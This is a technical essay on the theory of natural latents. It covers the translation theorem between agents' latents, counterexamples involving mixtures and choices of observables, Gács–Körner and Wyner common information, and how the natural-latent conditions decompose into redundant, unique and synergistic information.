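Two theories can make exactly the same predictions and still explain them with quite different unobserved variables. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model of the same observables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing which latent Bob uses. They make three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables.
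- They divide what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent satisfies mediation, so it fully explains how the two parts are related.

Under these assumptions, Alice has the guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. If her latent is natural, the guarantee follows from the theorem above, because Bob's latent is a mediator and so determines any redundant latent.

For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent. Mediation holds because once X₁ is known, it has no remaining uncertainty for X₂ to reduce. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

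The guarantee covers translation in only one direction. If Alice uses W and Bob uses (W, A), one can compute Alice's latent from Bob's but cannot recover A from Alice's. Translation works in both directions if Bob's latent is also natural.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the result to communication between humans and AI systems and to changes of scientific theory. Neither side needs to know the other's concepts in advance. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and uses a natural latent to explain the relationship between them, that latent will be a function of the latents in any later theory that fully explains the same relationship.

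However, a latent can be a function of Bob's latent and still be hard to compute from it. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this general limit of information theory with cryptographic functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such a function f is one-to-one, X and f(X) have the highest possible mutual information, yet nobody who has only f(X) could find X in a reasonable time. Wentworth agreed that his results did not address how a system represents its abstractions. The translation theorem does not address this either, so a network could contain a concept in a form that no practical method can read.

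### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The prior over the coin's bias is uniform between 0 and 1.

The observables are the two batches. The coin's bias is a mediator with zero mediation error, because the batches are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is an approximately redundant latent. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second batch, which usually has the same median, leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it.

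A rough calculation explains this number. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The two medians are therefore likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 0.06. In that range, the other batch's median has up to about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

If we use the larger redundancy error for both batches, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, so the second bound is quite close.

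The median is not a natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the batches share. The batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and about 2.9 bits remain after one learns the first median. The exact bias contains too much information, because it has infinitely many digits and no finite batch of flips can determine them all. One would have to round it or use a looser version of redundancy that tolerates random noise in the latent, which raises the question of whether a noise-free latent can do nearly as well.

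### Agents whose predictions differ

The translation theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, which two networks trained on different data will not do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), by the theory's developers, gives a counterexample showing that whether similar predictions guarantee similar natural latents depends on what "similar" means.

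In the example, a channel receives 1 million random bits, X₁, and outputs 1 million bits, X₂. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and the output equals the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

For Alice, the whole input is an approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, and the output determines it unless the channel is broken. That unlikely case contributes about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits of uncertainty, or roughly a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is an approximate natural latent, because the input and output share only about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are almost perfect, but Alice's contains 1 million bits about the observables and Bob's contains none.

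The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions is the average evidence, in bits, that the observations provide for the true distribution against the other. In the counterexample, it is about 50 bits in each direction, because 50 bits of evidence are enough to overcome odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1. The latents differ by far more, a million bits. In larger versions of the example, this difference can grow exponentially with the divergence, even as both latents become more exact.

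Several readers replied that Alice and Bob do not really have similar views, because they expect opposite results and one use of the channel would show who is right. A scientist may also rightly adopt a new set of concepts after reading a short but decisive paper. Another reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep two models of the channel, each with its own latent, and assign a probability to each. These are good reasons not to expect the same problem whenever two networks learn from slightly different data, but they do not provide a version of the theorem for such networks.

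*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers three ways to repair the theory. The first is to measure similarity with something other than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, although that divergence usefully connects the theory to the rest of information theory and to thermodynamics. The second is to assume a single true distribution that both agents try to learn. The third is to accept only natural latents constructed by resampling the observables. In the example, these latents still differ by about 1 million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the observables. A bound added in July 2024 extends this result to other cases, but it weakens as the number of observables grows.

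*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves a related theorem, motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same property. If a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of several distributions, and stays so when their weights change, then it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. Neither latent in the channel example meets this condition. When the working and broken channels have equal weight, the constant has a mediation error of about half a million bits, and the full input has a redundancy error of about the same size.

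### The choice of observables

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world in the same way. They need to agree on only two parts, but the result can depend entirely on which parts they choose.

The mixed system has eight equally likely states, one for each combination of W, A and B. If the observables are (W, A) and (W, B), the natural latent is W. But the observables (W, A) and B also describe the same states. These are independent, so the natural latent is a constant and the redundancy is gone, although both descriptions contain the same information.

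Chan, Lang and Jenner gave a more physical example, in which two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions are redundant because either one reveals the side. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and this description need not contain any redundancy.

Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division, because things interact mainly with their neighbours in space and time, and an observer's sensors are also in particular places. Changing how one describes a single region makes no difference to the theory, and he saw no good reason to use variables that mix several distant regions. The critics were not convinced. They argued that a centre of mass is a reasonable variable, even though it mixes the positions of all the particles in an object. They also noted that a series of changes to small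 overlapping regions can add up to a change that mixes distant ones.

The argument from physical space is weaker inside a neural network. Researchers can choose individual neurons, combinations of neurons, attention heads or layers as the observables. A latent that is natural for one choice may not be natural for another.

### When no natural latent exists

The translation theorem applies only if Alice has a natural latent, and many systems do not have one. Exact natural latents are especially rare, since even slight noise usually rules them out.

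For three flips of a coin with an unknown bias, no latent satisfies both mediation and strong redundancy. Strong redundancy requires the latent to be a function of the first flip, so it must be either a constant or equivalent to that flip. A constant does not mediate, because each flip provides a little information about the bias and thus about the other flips. The first flip is not redundant, because the other flips do not determine it. The bias would mediate, but one flip is far from enough to determine it.

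Variables with no useful natural latent sometimes have one when they are grouped differently. In the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, each point on a grid has a tiny magnet that tends to align with its neighbours. Because of these local interactions, the individual magnets have no useful natural latent, but large chunks of the grid that are far apart may have one. If the interactions are strong, it is the direction most magnets point. If they are weak, distant chunks are independent and the natural latent is a constant.

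Categories with subcategories are harder to capture with a natural latent. Two firs share features that a fir and an acacia do not. A latent must omit these features to be recoverable from every tree, but then it cannot explain why two firs resemble each other. Individual trees of mixed species therefore have no natural latent. One proposed solution is a hierarchy, with a natural latent for each species and another for what these latents have in common. This may match how people think about trees, but the translation theorem then has to apply separately at each level, with a suitable choice of observables.

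### Concepts that no single part reveals

Some concepts seem to depend on synergistic information. A reader of Wentworth's work pointed out that no single atom reveals that it belongs to a dog, because an atom in the same state could be part of a cat or an elephant. The fact that the object is a dog is therefore not strongly redundant across its atoms. Larger pieces or a fragment of DNA may reveal it, but this does not work for every system. In a precisely engineered nanomachine, the position of one arm might be compatible with several states of the whole machine, and there may be no small part that reveals which state the machine is in.

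One possible solution is to use the whole object at different times as the observables. Each frame of a video shows that the animal is a dog, so this fact is redundant across frames even if it is synergistic within each one. The reader who raised the problem found this unsatisfying because many concepts seem to describe how the parts of a thing fit together at one moment.

The theory's developers accepted that neither version of redundancy suits such cases. Strong redundancy is too strict because any single atom would have to be enough to identify the dog, while weak redundancy only requires that the dog stay identifiable when any one atom is removed, even though one can remove far more and still recognise it. They would prefer an intermediate condition, such as being able to identify the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms.

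The obvious version of this condition fails because of encodings that resemble the exclusive-or. One can spread a message over many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it, while any smaller group reveals nothing. The three neurons are a small example, since any two reveal the full state of the image and no single one does. The large constructions need each variable to hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting the size of the variables might exclude them, but nobody in that discussion had proved this. Until someone does, strong natural latents cover concepts that are visible in each part, and they may miss those that exist only in the arrangement of the parts.

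### Criticism of the wider programme

Chan, Lang and Jenner found the general idea plausible but thought the early theorems supported it less than Wentworth had suggested. Wentworth had used the telephone theorem to argue that distant parts of a system interact only through small summaries. But the theorem does not limit the size of the summary, and it applies even to a chain that preserves every detail of the original message. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much.

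The early theorems also described an infinite limit, whereas useful concepts apply at limited distances. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, made a similar criticism in 2023 after long discussions with Wentworth. He found that one of the main results about redundant information required infinitely many variables, so he could learn nothing from it about an ordinary concept such as "window", which has only finitely many instances. Wentworth later said that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite systems. The 2025 theorem largely resolves this objection, since it works for two observables and gives the size of every error.

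Soares's other main criticism still applies. Wentworth had tried to show that, given the right abstraction, the remaining details of a system follow a mathematically simple kind of distribution. The theorem he used assumes that a small summary of the details exists. Soares argued that the existence of this summary was what needed explaining, and Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. He later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of the link to redundant information was wrong, and that he thought the claim itself had an 80% chance of being false. The translation theorem has a similar gap, because it does not explain when the world, or a trained network, will contain a natural latent.

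Soares also worried that the definition of a concept might be circular. If "window" means whatever one can infer about one window from all the others, one must already know which objects are windows to define it. Wentworth answers that clustering algorithms have the same problem and still work. They alternate between assigning objects to groups and calculating each group's typical properties, and they usually settle on one of a few stable results. The result could still depend on which properties one measures, but Wentworth expects this choice to make little difference for good concepts. For example, one can distinguish dogs from other animals by their faces, fur, barks or genomes, and get nearly the same group each time.

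The theorem makes the natural latent unique only for a given set of observables, so it does not settle how many concepts of this kind there are. Almost any group of animals, such as grey dogs with three legs, has its own shared properties. Soares expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a very large number of abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it used. Wentworth expects the world to narrow the choice much further. Only experiments on trained systems can decide between these views, and Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that hardly any had been done.

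## Common information and the errors of approximate natural latents

Mutual information measures how many bits two observables share, but there may be no variable that carries exactly those bits. In the 1970s, information theorists proposed two ways to represent the shared information as a variable. Peter Gács and János Körner looked for the largest variable that one can compute from either observable alone, which matches Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition. Aaron Wyner looked for the smallest variable that fully explains how the observables are related, which matches Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition. The theorems from this work therefore show when an exact natural latent exists, and how large the errors must be when it does not.

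### What both observables determine

Gács–Körner common information, which Kolchinsky's measure gives when the target is a copy of the sources, is the entropy of the largest variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine. We can find this variable by listing the possible values of X₁ in one column and those of X₂ in another, then drawing a line between any two values that can occur together. Any variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine must have the same value at both ends of every line, so it is constant across each connected set of values. The largest such variable records which connected set the current values belong to.

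In the mixed system, X₁ = (W, A) and X₂ = (W, B), so the lines connect only values with the same W. There are two equally likely connected sets, so the common information is 1 bit.

Even slight noise can connect all the values. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy of it, except that a new coin toss replaces the copy 1% of the time. All four combinations of values are possible, so the lines form a single connected set. The Gács–Körner common information falls from 1 bit to 0, while the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits. If the coin toss replaces the copy 10% of the time, the mutual information is still 0.714 bits.

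The common information is this sensitive because it depends only on which combinations are possible, not on how probable they are. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) explains that even with long sequences of such noisy bits, two people cannot reliably agree on a single random bit without communicating. A little communication can make much more of the shared information usable.

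### What explains the dependence

Wyner common information is the least information that a latent must carry to make the observables independent:

C_W = min I(X₁,X₂;Λ), over all latents Λ with I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0

Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is the same bit, flipped 10% of the time. X₁ could serve as the latent, but it carries a full bit of information about the observables. Wyner found a latent that carries less. His Λ is a hidden fair bit, and both observables are noisy copies of it, each independently wrong 5.28% of the time. The copies differ when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.0528 × 0.9472 ≈ 0.1, as required.

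Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, give the general formula for a flip probability q of at most one half. If h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, then

C_W = 1 + h(q) − 2h(a), where a = (1 − √(1 − 2q))/2

For q = 0.1, this is 1 + 0.469 − 2 × 0.298 = 0.873 bits. The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and the Gács–Körner common information is 0.

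Both kinds of common information correspond to message lengths in a communication problem. A sender has to tell one person X₁ and another X₂, using one shared message and a private message for each person. Gács–Körner common information is the longest the shared message can be if neither person receives anything unnecessary. Wyner common information is the shortest it can be if the three messages together contain no repetition. For the flipped bit, a shared message of 0.873 bits and two private messages of 0.298 bits each add up to 1.469 bits, the joint entropy of the two observables. These lengths are averages over many repetitions of this task.

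### When an exact natural latent exists

Mutual information always lies between the two kinds of common information:

Gács–Körner ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ Wyner

The first inequality holds because X₁ and X₂ each determine the common variable, so they share at least as much information as it contains. The second holds because X₁ and X₂ share information only through the mediator, so the mediator must carry at least that much.

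If an exact natural latent exists, all three quantities are equal. Each observable determines the latent, so the latent's entropy is at most the Gács–Körner common information. The latent is also a mediator, so its entropy is at least the Wyner common information. The Wyner common information, the largest of the three quantities, is therefore no greater than the Gács–Körner common information, the smallest.

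The converse is also true. Banerjee and Griffith note that the mutual information equals the Gács–Körner common information plus the mediation error of the largest common variable. If the mutual information equals the Gács–Körner common information, this error is zero and the common variable is a natural latent. They also show that the mutual information equals either kind of common information only if it equals both.

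Allowing random noise in the latent does not change this result. Suppose X₂ adds no information about Λ once X₁ is known, and vice versa. By a standard lemma, all the information Λ carries about the observables then comes from some variable that each observable determines on its own. If the only such variable is a constant, Λ carries no information about the observables.

### Two thermometers

Now suppose that two thermometers measure the temperature of a room, with independent errors of equal size. If the temperature and the errors are Gaussian, so are the readings. Let ρ be the correlation between the readings, where 0 < ρ < 1. The mutual information and Wyner common information are

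I(X₁;X₂) = ½ log₂ (1/(1 − ρ²))

C_W = ½ log₂ ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

The true temperature is the smallest mediator. In standardised units, each reading is √ρ times the true temperature plus √(1 − ρ) times an independent error.

The Gács–Körner common information is zero whenever the correlation between the readings is below 1. A common variable would be a function of each reading, and these two functions would always agree, so their correlation would be 1. But if two Gaussian variables have a correlation of ρ, a function of one and a function of the other can have a correlation of at most ρ.

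| System | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed system | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied bit, replaced 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Bit flipped 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Gaussian pair, ρ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.792 |
| Gaussian pair, ρ = 0.9 | 0 | 1.198 | 2.124 |
| Gaussian pair, ρ = 0.99 | 0 | 2.826 | 3.818 |

*All values in bits.*

Only the mixed system has an exact natural latent. For the Gaussian pair, the difference between the last two columns is log₂(1 + ρ). It approaches 1 bit as the thermometers improve, even though both quantities grow without limit.

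### The trade-off between mediation and redundancy

Conditional entropy, H(Λ|X₁), does not work as a redundancy error for a continuous latent such as the exact temperature. A looser definition uses conditional mutual information, I(Λ;X₂|X₁), which is the information the second reading adds about the latent once the first is known. The rest of this discussion of Gaussian errors uses the looser definition.

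For any latent and any two observables, the chain rule gives

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The last term is the mediation error. If it is zero, the sum of the two redundancy errors is the latent's information about the observables minus the mutual information between the observables. The smallest possible sum is therefore the Wyner common information minus the mutual information. For the bit flipped 10% of the time, this is 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits for each observable.

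For the thermometers, a perfect mediator has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) for at least one of the readings, and the true temperature has exactly this error for both. As ρ approaches 1, the error rises toward half a bit, because a second reading then nearly halves the variance of the temperature estimate. Halving the variance adds half a bit of information, however precise the thermometers are. Similarly, the second batch of 1,000 coin flips doubles the data and adds about half a bit of information about the coin's bias.

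A latent can have smaller redundancy errors if it leaves some of the dependence unexplained. Sula and Gastpar calculated the least information that a latent must carry for any permitted mediation error m, and proved that no non-Gaussian latent can do better for Gaussian observables. Substituting their result into the equation above gives the smallest possible value for the larger of the two redundancy errors:

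r = ½ log₂ ((1 + ρ)/(1 + α)), where α = √(1 − 2^(−2m))

Here α is the correlation that remains between the readings given the best latent. It is 0 when m = 0 and ρ when m equals the mutual information, in which case the latent can be a constant. The table shows the trade-off for ρ = 0.9.

| Mediation error | Smallest redundancy error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.010 | 0.383 |
| 0.100 | 0.241 |
| 0.183 | 0.183 |
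| 0.500 | 0.077 |
| 1.198 | 0 |

*Values in bits. The redundancy error is for each observable.*

Leaving 0.1 bits, or 8%, of the mutual information unexplained reduces the redundancy error by almost half. Further increases of the same size reduce it by less.

The two errors are equal at ½ log₂((1 + ρ)²/(1 + 2ρ)). No latent can have all its errors below this value, which is 0.085 bits for ρ = 0.5 and approaches 0.208 bits as ρ approaches 1. If the readings are identical, the value drops to zero because either reading is then a perfect natural latent.

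As observers come closer to agreeing, the error of a natural latent grows in bits but shrinks as a fraction of the mutual information. The balanced error is 41% of the mutual information for ρ = 0.5 and only 7% for ρ = 0.99. Readings from better thermometers match to more digits of the temperature and differ only in the finer ones.

This lower limit also does not apply to every noisy variable. For the copied bit that a coin toss replaces 1% of the time, Wyner's latent has no mediation error and redundancy errors of 0.02 bits, which shrink to zero as the noise does. A bit has no finer digits for observers to disagree about, so concepts with a few distinct values can be much closer to natural than continuous quantities.

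### Many correlated directions

Two sets of measurements, such as the activations of two layers, can be correlated in many ways at once. If they are jointly Gaussian, canonical correlation analysis can separate these correlations. It finds the combination of variables in each set that gives the strongest correlation between the sets, then the next strongest, and so on. The resulting pairs, or directions, are independent of one another and have correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, ….

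Sula and Gastpar show how the best latent divides a permitted mediation error among these directions. The latent reduces every correlation above a common value, α, to α and leaves the others unchanged. They compare this to filling containers of different heights to a common water level.

For example, take three directions with correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If α = 0.4, the latent contains 1.513 bits about the first direction, 0.181 bits about the second and none about the third. The mediation error is 0.126 bits for each of the first two directions and 0.029 bits for the third, for a total of 0.281 bits. The redundancy error is 0.270 bits for each set of measurements.

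As the permitted mediation error increases, the latent loses directions one at a time. It uses all three up to an error of 0.088 bits, two up to 0.444 bits, and one until the error reaches the full mutual information of 1.435 bits. The latent's information about each direction shrinks smoothly to zero before that direction disappears.

This implies that if two observers move apart and all their correlations weaken, the concept they share should lose its weakest components first rather than become equally vague in every respect. This prediction is testable, but it depends on the Gaussian assumption, and activations in a trained network are often far from Gaussian.

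### Can one remove the noise from a latent?

Researchers call a natural latent "stochastic" if they measure its redundancy errors by conditional mutual information, and "deterministic" if they use conditional entropy. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, but the reverse is not true, because adding any amount of unrelated random noise to a stochastic natural latent doesn't increase its errors, even though no observable can reveal that noise.

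*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains that the stricter, deterministic version is appealing because it makes the latent approximately unique. The looser, stochastic version is easier to find in data, because it only requires finding three variables where conditioning on any one makes the other two nearly independent. It would be useful to know that a good deterministic natural latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does.

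One reader of the work suggested the example of a bathroom whose temperature may explain both whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Neither observation shows the exact temperature, but if both change at about the same temperature, either one shows whether the room is above or below it. This coarser fact is then an approximately deterministic natural latent.

In April 2025, the theory's developers offered $500 for a general proof, and in August they published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof had three steps:

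1. Replace the latent with a new one drawn at random using only one of the observables. The other observable then adds nothing about the new latent, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The other errors were supposed to stay small.
2. Improve the new latent until no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge any values of this latent that imply the same distribution for an observable. The errors do not increase, and the merged latent is a function of the observable used in the first step.

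One step in the argument was invalid, and the developers could not repair it. In August 2026, one of them completed a different proof with help from large language models, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The new theorem covers any two observables with finitely many values. For every latent, there is a function of the observables whose three deterministic errors add up to at most 1,771 times the sum of the latent's three stochastic errors. Later computer-checked work reduced this factor to 96, showed that it cannot be below 1.948, and extended the result to more than two observables.

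The original question therefore has a positive answer, but the known guarantee is weak. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.96 bits. For two binary neurons, this bound is almost useless, because their mutual information is at most 1 bit and a constant latent would do nearly as well. The best possible factor is unknown.

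The theorem also has to allow errors to move between the conditions. For the bit flipped 10% of the time, a latent that reveals X₁ in 1% of cases and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and redundancy errors that add up to 0.0047 bits. A constant latent has a slightly larger mediation error, 0.531 bits. If the theorem doesn't allow this increase, every remaining deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times the original latent's total. Making the original latent blank more often increases this ratio without limit.

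Gaussian observables suggest that the typical loss is much smaller. The trade-off formula gives the smallest possible sum of the three stochastic errors, which Banerjee and Griffith had proposed as a measure of how far two variables are from having an exact natural latent. For correlations up to 0.5, the latent that minimizes this sum is a constant, which is already deterministic, so nothing is lost. Readings this weakly correlated also have no shared concept that would justify the errors it introduces.

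For correlations above 0.5, the smallest sum of errors for a stochastic latent is about log₂(1 + ρ) − 0.377 bits, which rises to 0.623 bits as ρ approaches 1. Rounding one of the variables gives a deterministic latent. If one rounds the first of two very accurate thermometer readings to intervals about 3.5 times as wide as the typical error in predicting it from the second, the mediation error is about 0.50 bits. The first reading determines the rounded value, and the second leaves about 0.75 bits of uncertainty about it. The total of 1.25 bits is about twice the stochastic minimum, compared with the factor of 96 in the general theorem.

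### Common information as a measure of redundancy

Common information also suggests a redundancy measure for PID, which is the amount of information about the target in the largest variable that each source determines. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) evaluates a measure based on this idea. The measure gives the expected values of 1 bit for the copied bit and 0 for the two-bit copy.

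Noise can also make the synergy negative. Suppose the first source is an exact copy of a one-bit target, and the second is a copy that a coin toss replaces 1% of the time. There is no longer a non-constant variable that each source determines on its own, so the redundancy is 0. The first source has 1 bit of unique information and the second has 0.955 bits, but together they carry only 1 bit about the target, so the synergy must be 1 − 1 − 0.955 = −0.955 bits.

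Griffith and Ho's measure is less strict and solves this example by using the noisy copy as the common variable, which gives 0.955 bits of redundancy and no synergy. It still produces negative atoms for some other pairs of sources.

Banerjee and Griffith conclude that no redundancy measure based on common information can guarantee a non-negative PID, and that a suitable measure cannot come from optimising over a single additional variable. They state their impossibility result for independent sources, whose redundancy can only be mechanistic. However, the standard equations for two independent sources give

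S = R + I(X₁;X₂|T)

which cannot be negative if R is not. Their result for independent sources must therefore depend on further requirements. The noisy copy is a clearer demonstration of the problem, at least for the strict measure, because its sources are correlated and the negative synergy follows directly from the equations.

Later measures fit the broader conclusion. Kolchinsky's redundancy optimises over one variable and can give negative atoms, while BROJA optimises over a whole joint distribution and gives no negative atoms for two sources.

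Wyner common information is even less suitable as a measure of redundancy. It can exceed the mutual information between the variables, and Banerjee and Griffith point out that it never decreases when another variable is added, since the latent then has more dependence to explain. The monotonicity axiom requires that redundancy never increase when a variable is added.

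## The natural latent conditions written as redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

A PID needs a target. The theory of natural latents does not start with one, but a proposed latent can serve as the target, with the two observables as the sources. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* splits the redundancy errors into atoms this way. The mediation error can be rewritten similarly, so the conditions for a natural latent can be stated entirely in terms of redundant, unique and synergistic information.

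### The errors as sums of atoms

With Λ as the target, the standard equations are

I(X₁;Λ) = R + U₁
I(X₂;Λ) = R + U₂
I(X₁,X₂;Λ) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

If redundancy errors are measured by conditional mutual information, the error for X₁ is what X₂ adds about the latent once X₁ is known. This is the third line minus the first. The error for X₂ is the third line minus the second:

I(X₂;Λ|X₁) = U₂ + S
I(X₁;Λ|X₂) = U₁ + S

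The mediation error follows from co-information, which is R − S. Co-information stays the same when any of the three variables swap places, so it also equals I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|Λ). Therefore

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂) − R + S

If no atom is negative, both redundancy errors are zero only when U₁, U₂ and S are all zero. The mediation error is then zero only when R equals I(X₁;X₂). So a latent is exactly natural, in the looser sense that allows it to contain random noise, when all its information about the observables is redundant and equal in amount to their mutual information.

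Adding the three errors gives

I(X₁;X₂) − R + U₁ + U₂ + 3S

Synergy counts three times because it contributes to all three errors, so a bit of synergy in a candidate latent is worse than a bit of unique information.

Wentworth and Lorell's stricter definition measures redundancy errors by conditional entropy, which adds a term:

H(Λ|X₁) = U₂ + S + H(Λ|X₁,X₂)

The last term is the randomness that remains in the latent when both observables are known. It lies outside the PID, which divides only the information that the observables carry about the latent.

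The mediation error cannot be negative, so the synergy S must be at least R − I(X₁;X₂), the amount by which redundancy exceeds the mutual information between the sources. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* similarly finds that synergy is positive whenever some redundancy does not come from correlations between the sources. This explains why natural latents exclude mechanistic redundancy. If the latent is the AND of two independent bits, BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. The redundancy errors are 0.5 bits each and the mediation error is 0 − 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.189 bits, so the latent fails all three conditions.

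### Checking the identities on small systems

In the table, the identical sources are two copies of the same pair of independent fair bits, so their mutual information is 2 bits. Each independent source is one fair bit.

| Sources | Latent | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Redundancy error, each source | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | First bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
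| Identical | Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Identical | Both bits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*All values in bits. The redundancy errors are conditional mutual informations.*

Either source reveals the first bit, so it is fully redundant, but it is not a natural latent because the sources still share the second bit once the first is known. High redundancy about a candidate is therefore not enough to show that it is a natural latent, and one also has to compare that redundancy with the mutual information between the sources.

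The exclusive-or has a mediation error because knowing it makes the two independent bits dependent. A constant is the exact natural latent for these independent bits. For the identical sources, a constant has no redundancy errors but does not account for any of the 2 bits they share.

### How much the choice of measure matters

For the AND gate, measures with non-negative atoms give redundancies from 0 bits (the version of MMI that assigns no redundancy to uncorrelated sources) to 0.311 bits (MMI itself). Their values cannot differ this much for a good candidate for a natural latent.

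If no atom is negative, R is at most the smaller of I(X₁;Λ) and I(X₂;Λ), and at least the co-information. The gap between these limits is

min{I(X₁;Λ), I(X₂;Λ)} − [I(X₁;Λ) + I(X₂;Λ) − I(X₁,X₂;Λ)] = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − max{I(X₁;Λ), I(X₂;Λ)}

The right-hand side is the smaller of the two redundancy errors. So if either error is at most ε, all measures with non-negative atoms agree on the redundancy to within ε. Both errors must be small for nearly all the latent's information to be redundant. If both are at most ε, then U₁, U₂ and S are each at most ε, and *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that their sum is at most 2ε.

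When the observables are the fair bit and its copy that is flipped 10% of the time, Wyner's latent is a hidden bit of which both are noisy copies. It has redundancy errors of 0.171 bits and no mediation error. Each observable carries 0.702 bits about the latent, and the co-information is 0.531 bits. The redundancy must lie between these two values. BROJA and MMI give the upper value because the observables relate to the latent in the same way. The dependency measure of James and colleagues gives the lower value because the observables are independent once the latent is known. The bound therefore cannot be tightened in general. If the copy is replaced by a coin toss 1% of the time, the errors are 0.020 bits and the redundancy is between 0.955 and 0.975 bits under every such measure.

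Measures of redundancy can disagree more when the latent is continuous. For two thermometers whose readings have a correlation of 0.9, the redundancy about the true temperature could be anywhere from 1.198 to 1.661 bits.

For a poor candidate latent, whether the redundancy errors count as unique information or synergy can depend entirely on the measure used. In the mixed system, where X₁ = (W, A) and X₂ = (W, B), suppose the latent is everything, (W, A, B). Both redundancy errors are 1 bit. They are unique information under BROJA (R = 1, U₁ = U₂ = 1, S = 0) but synergy under MMI (R = 2, U₁ = U₂ = 0, S = 1).

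With a good candidate, it also matters less which variable is the target. Swapping a source with the target can change the redundancy under all 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare. But the three errors are the conditional mutual informations between each pair of variables given the third, so the swap only reorders them. If all three are at most ε, the swap changes the redundancy under a non-negative measure by at most ε.

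### Testing a candidate without a PID measure

All three errors are conditional mutual informations, so testing a candidate latent doesn't require choosing a redundancy measure. The choice matters only for explaining why a candidate failed. Unique information means that the latent includes something private to one observable, while synergy means that it describes a relationship between them. When both redundancy errors are large, the measures can disagree about the explanation, as they do in the example of (W, A, B).

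PID can even give a weaker result than the standard quantities. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* considers replacing a noisy latent Λ with a latent Λ′ that is a function of the observables and preserves three amounts: the information that X₁, X₂ and the pair carry about the latent. The mediation error then stays the same. Using PID atoms, the work bounds each conditional entropy H(Λ′|Xᵢ) by 2ε. The chain rule is enough to show that

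H(Λ′|X₁) = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(X₁;Λ) = I(X₂;Λ|X₁) ≤ ε

which is half as large and requires no assumption about atoms. The harder problem is whether a suitable Λ′ exists. For the bit flipped 10% of the time, Wyner's latent carries 0.873 bits about the observables, and no function of the two bits has exactly that entropy. The theorem proved in August 2026 avoids this problem by allowing the errors to grow.

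The work's main result also has a simple form in terms of atoms. If the latent is a function of the observables, its entropy equals R + U₁ + U₂ + S, and so

I(X₁;Λ) + I(X₂;Λ) = H(Λ) + (R − S)
H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂) = H(Λ) − (R − S)
I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂) − (R − S)

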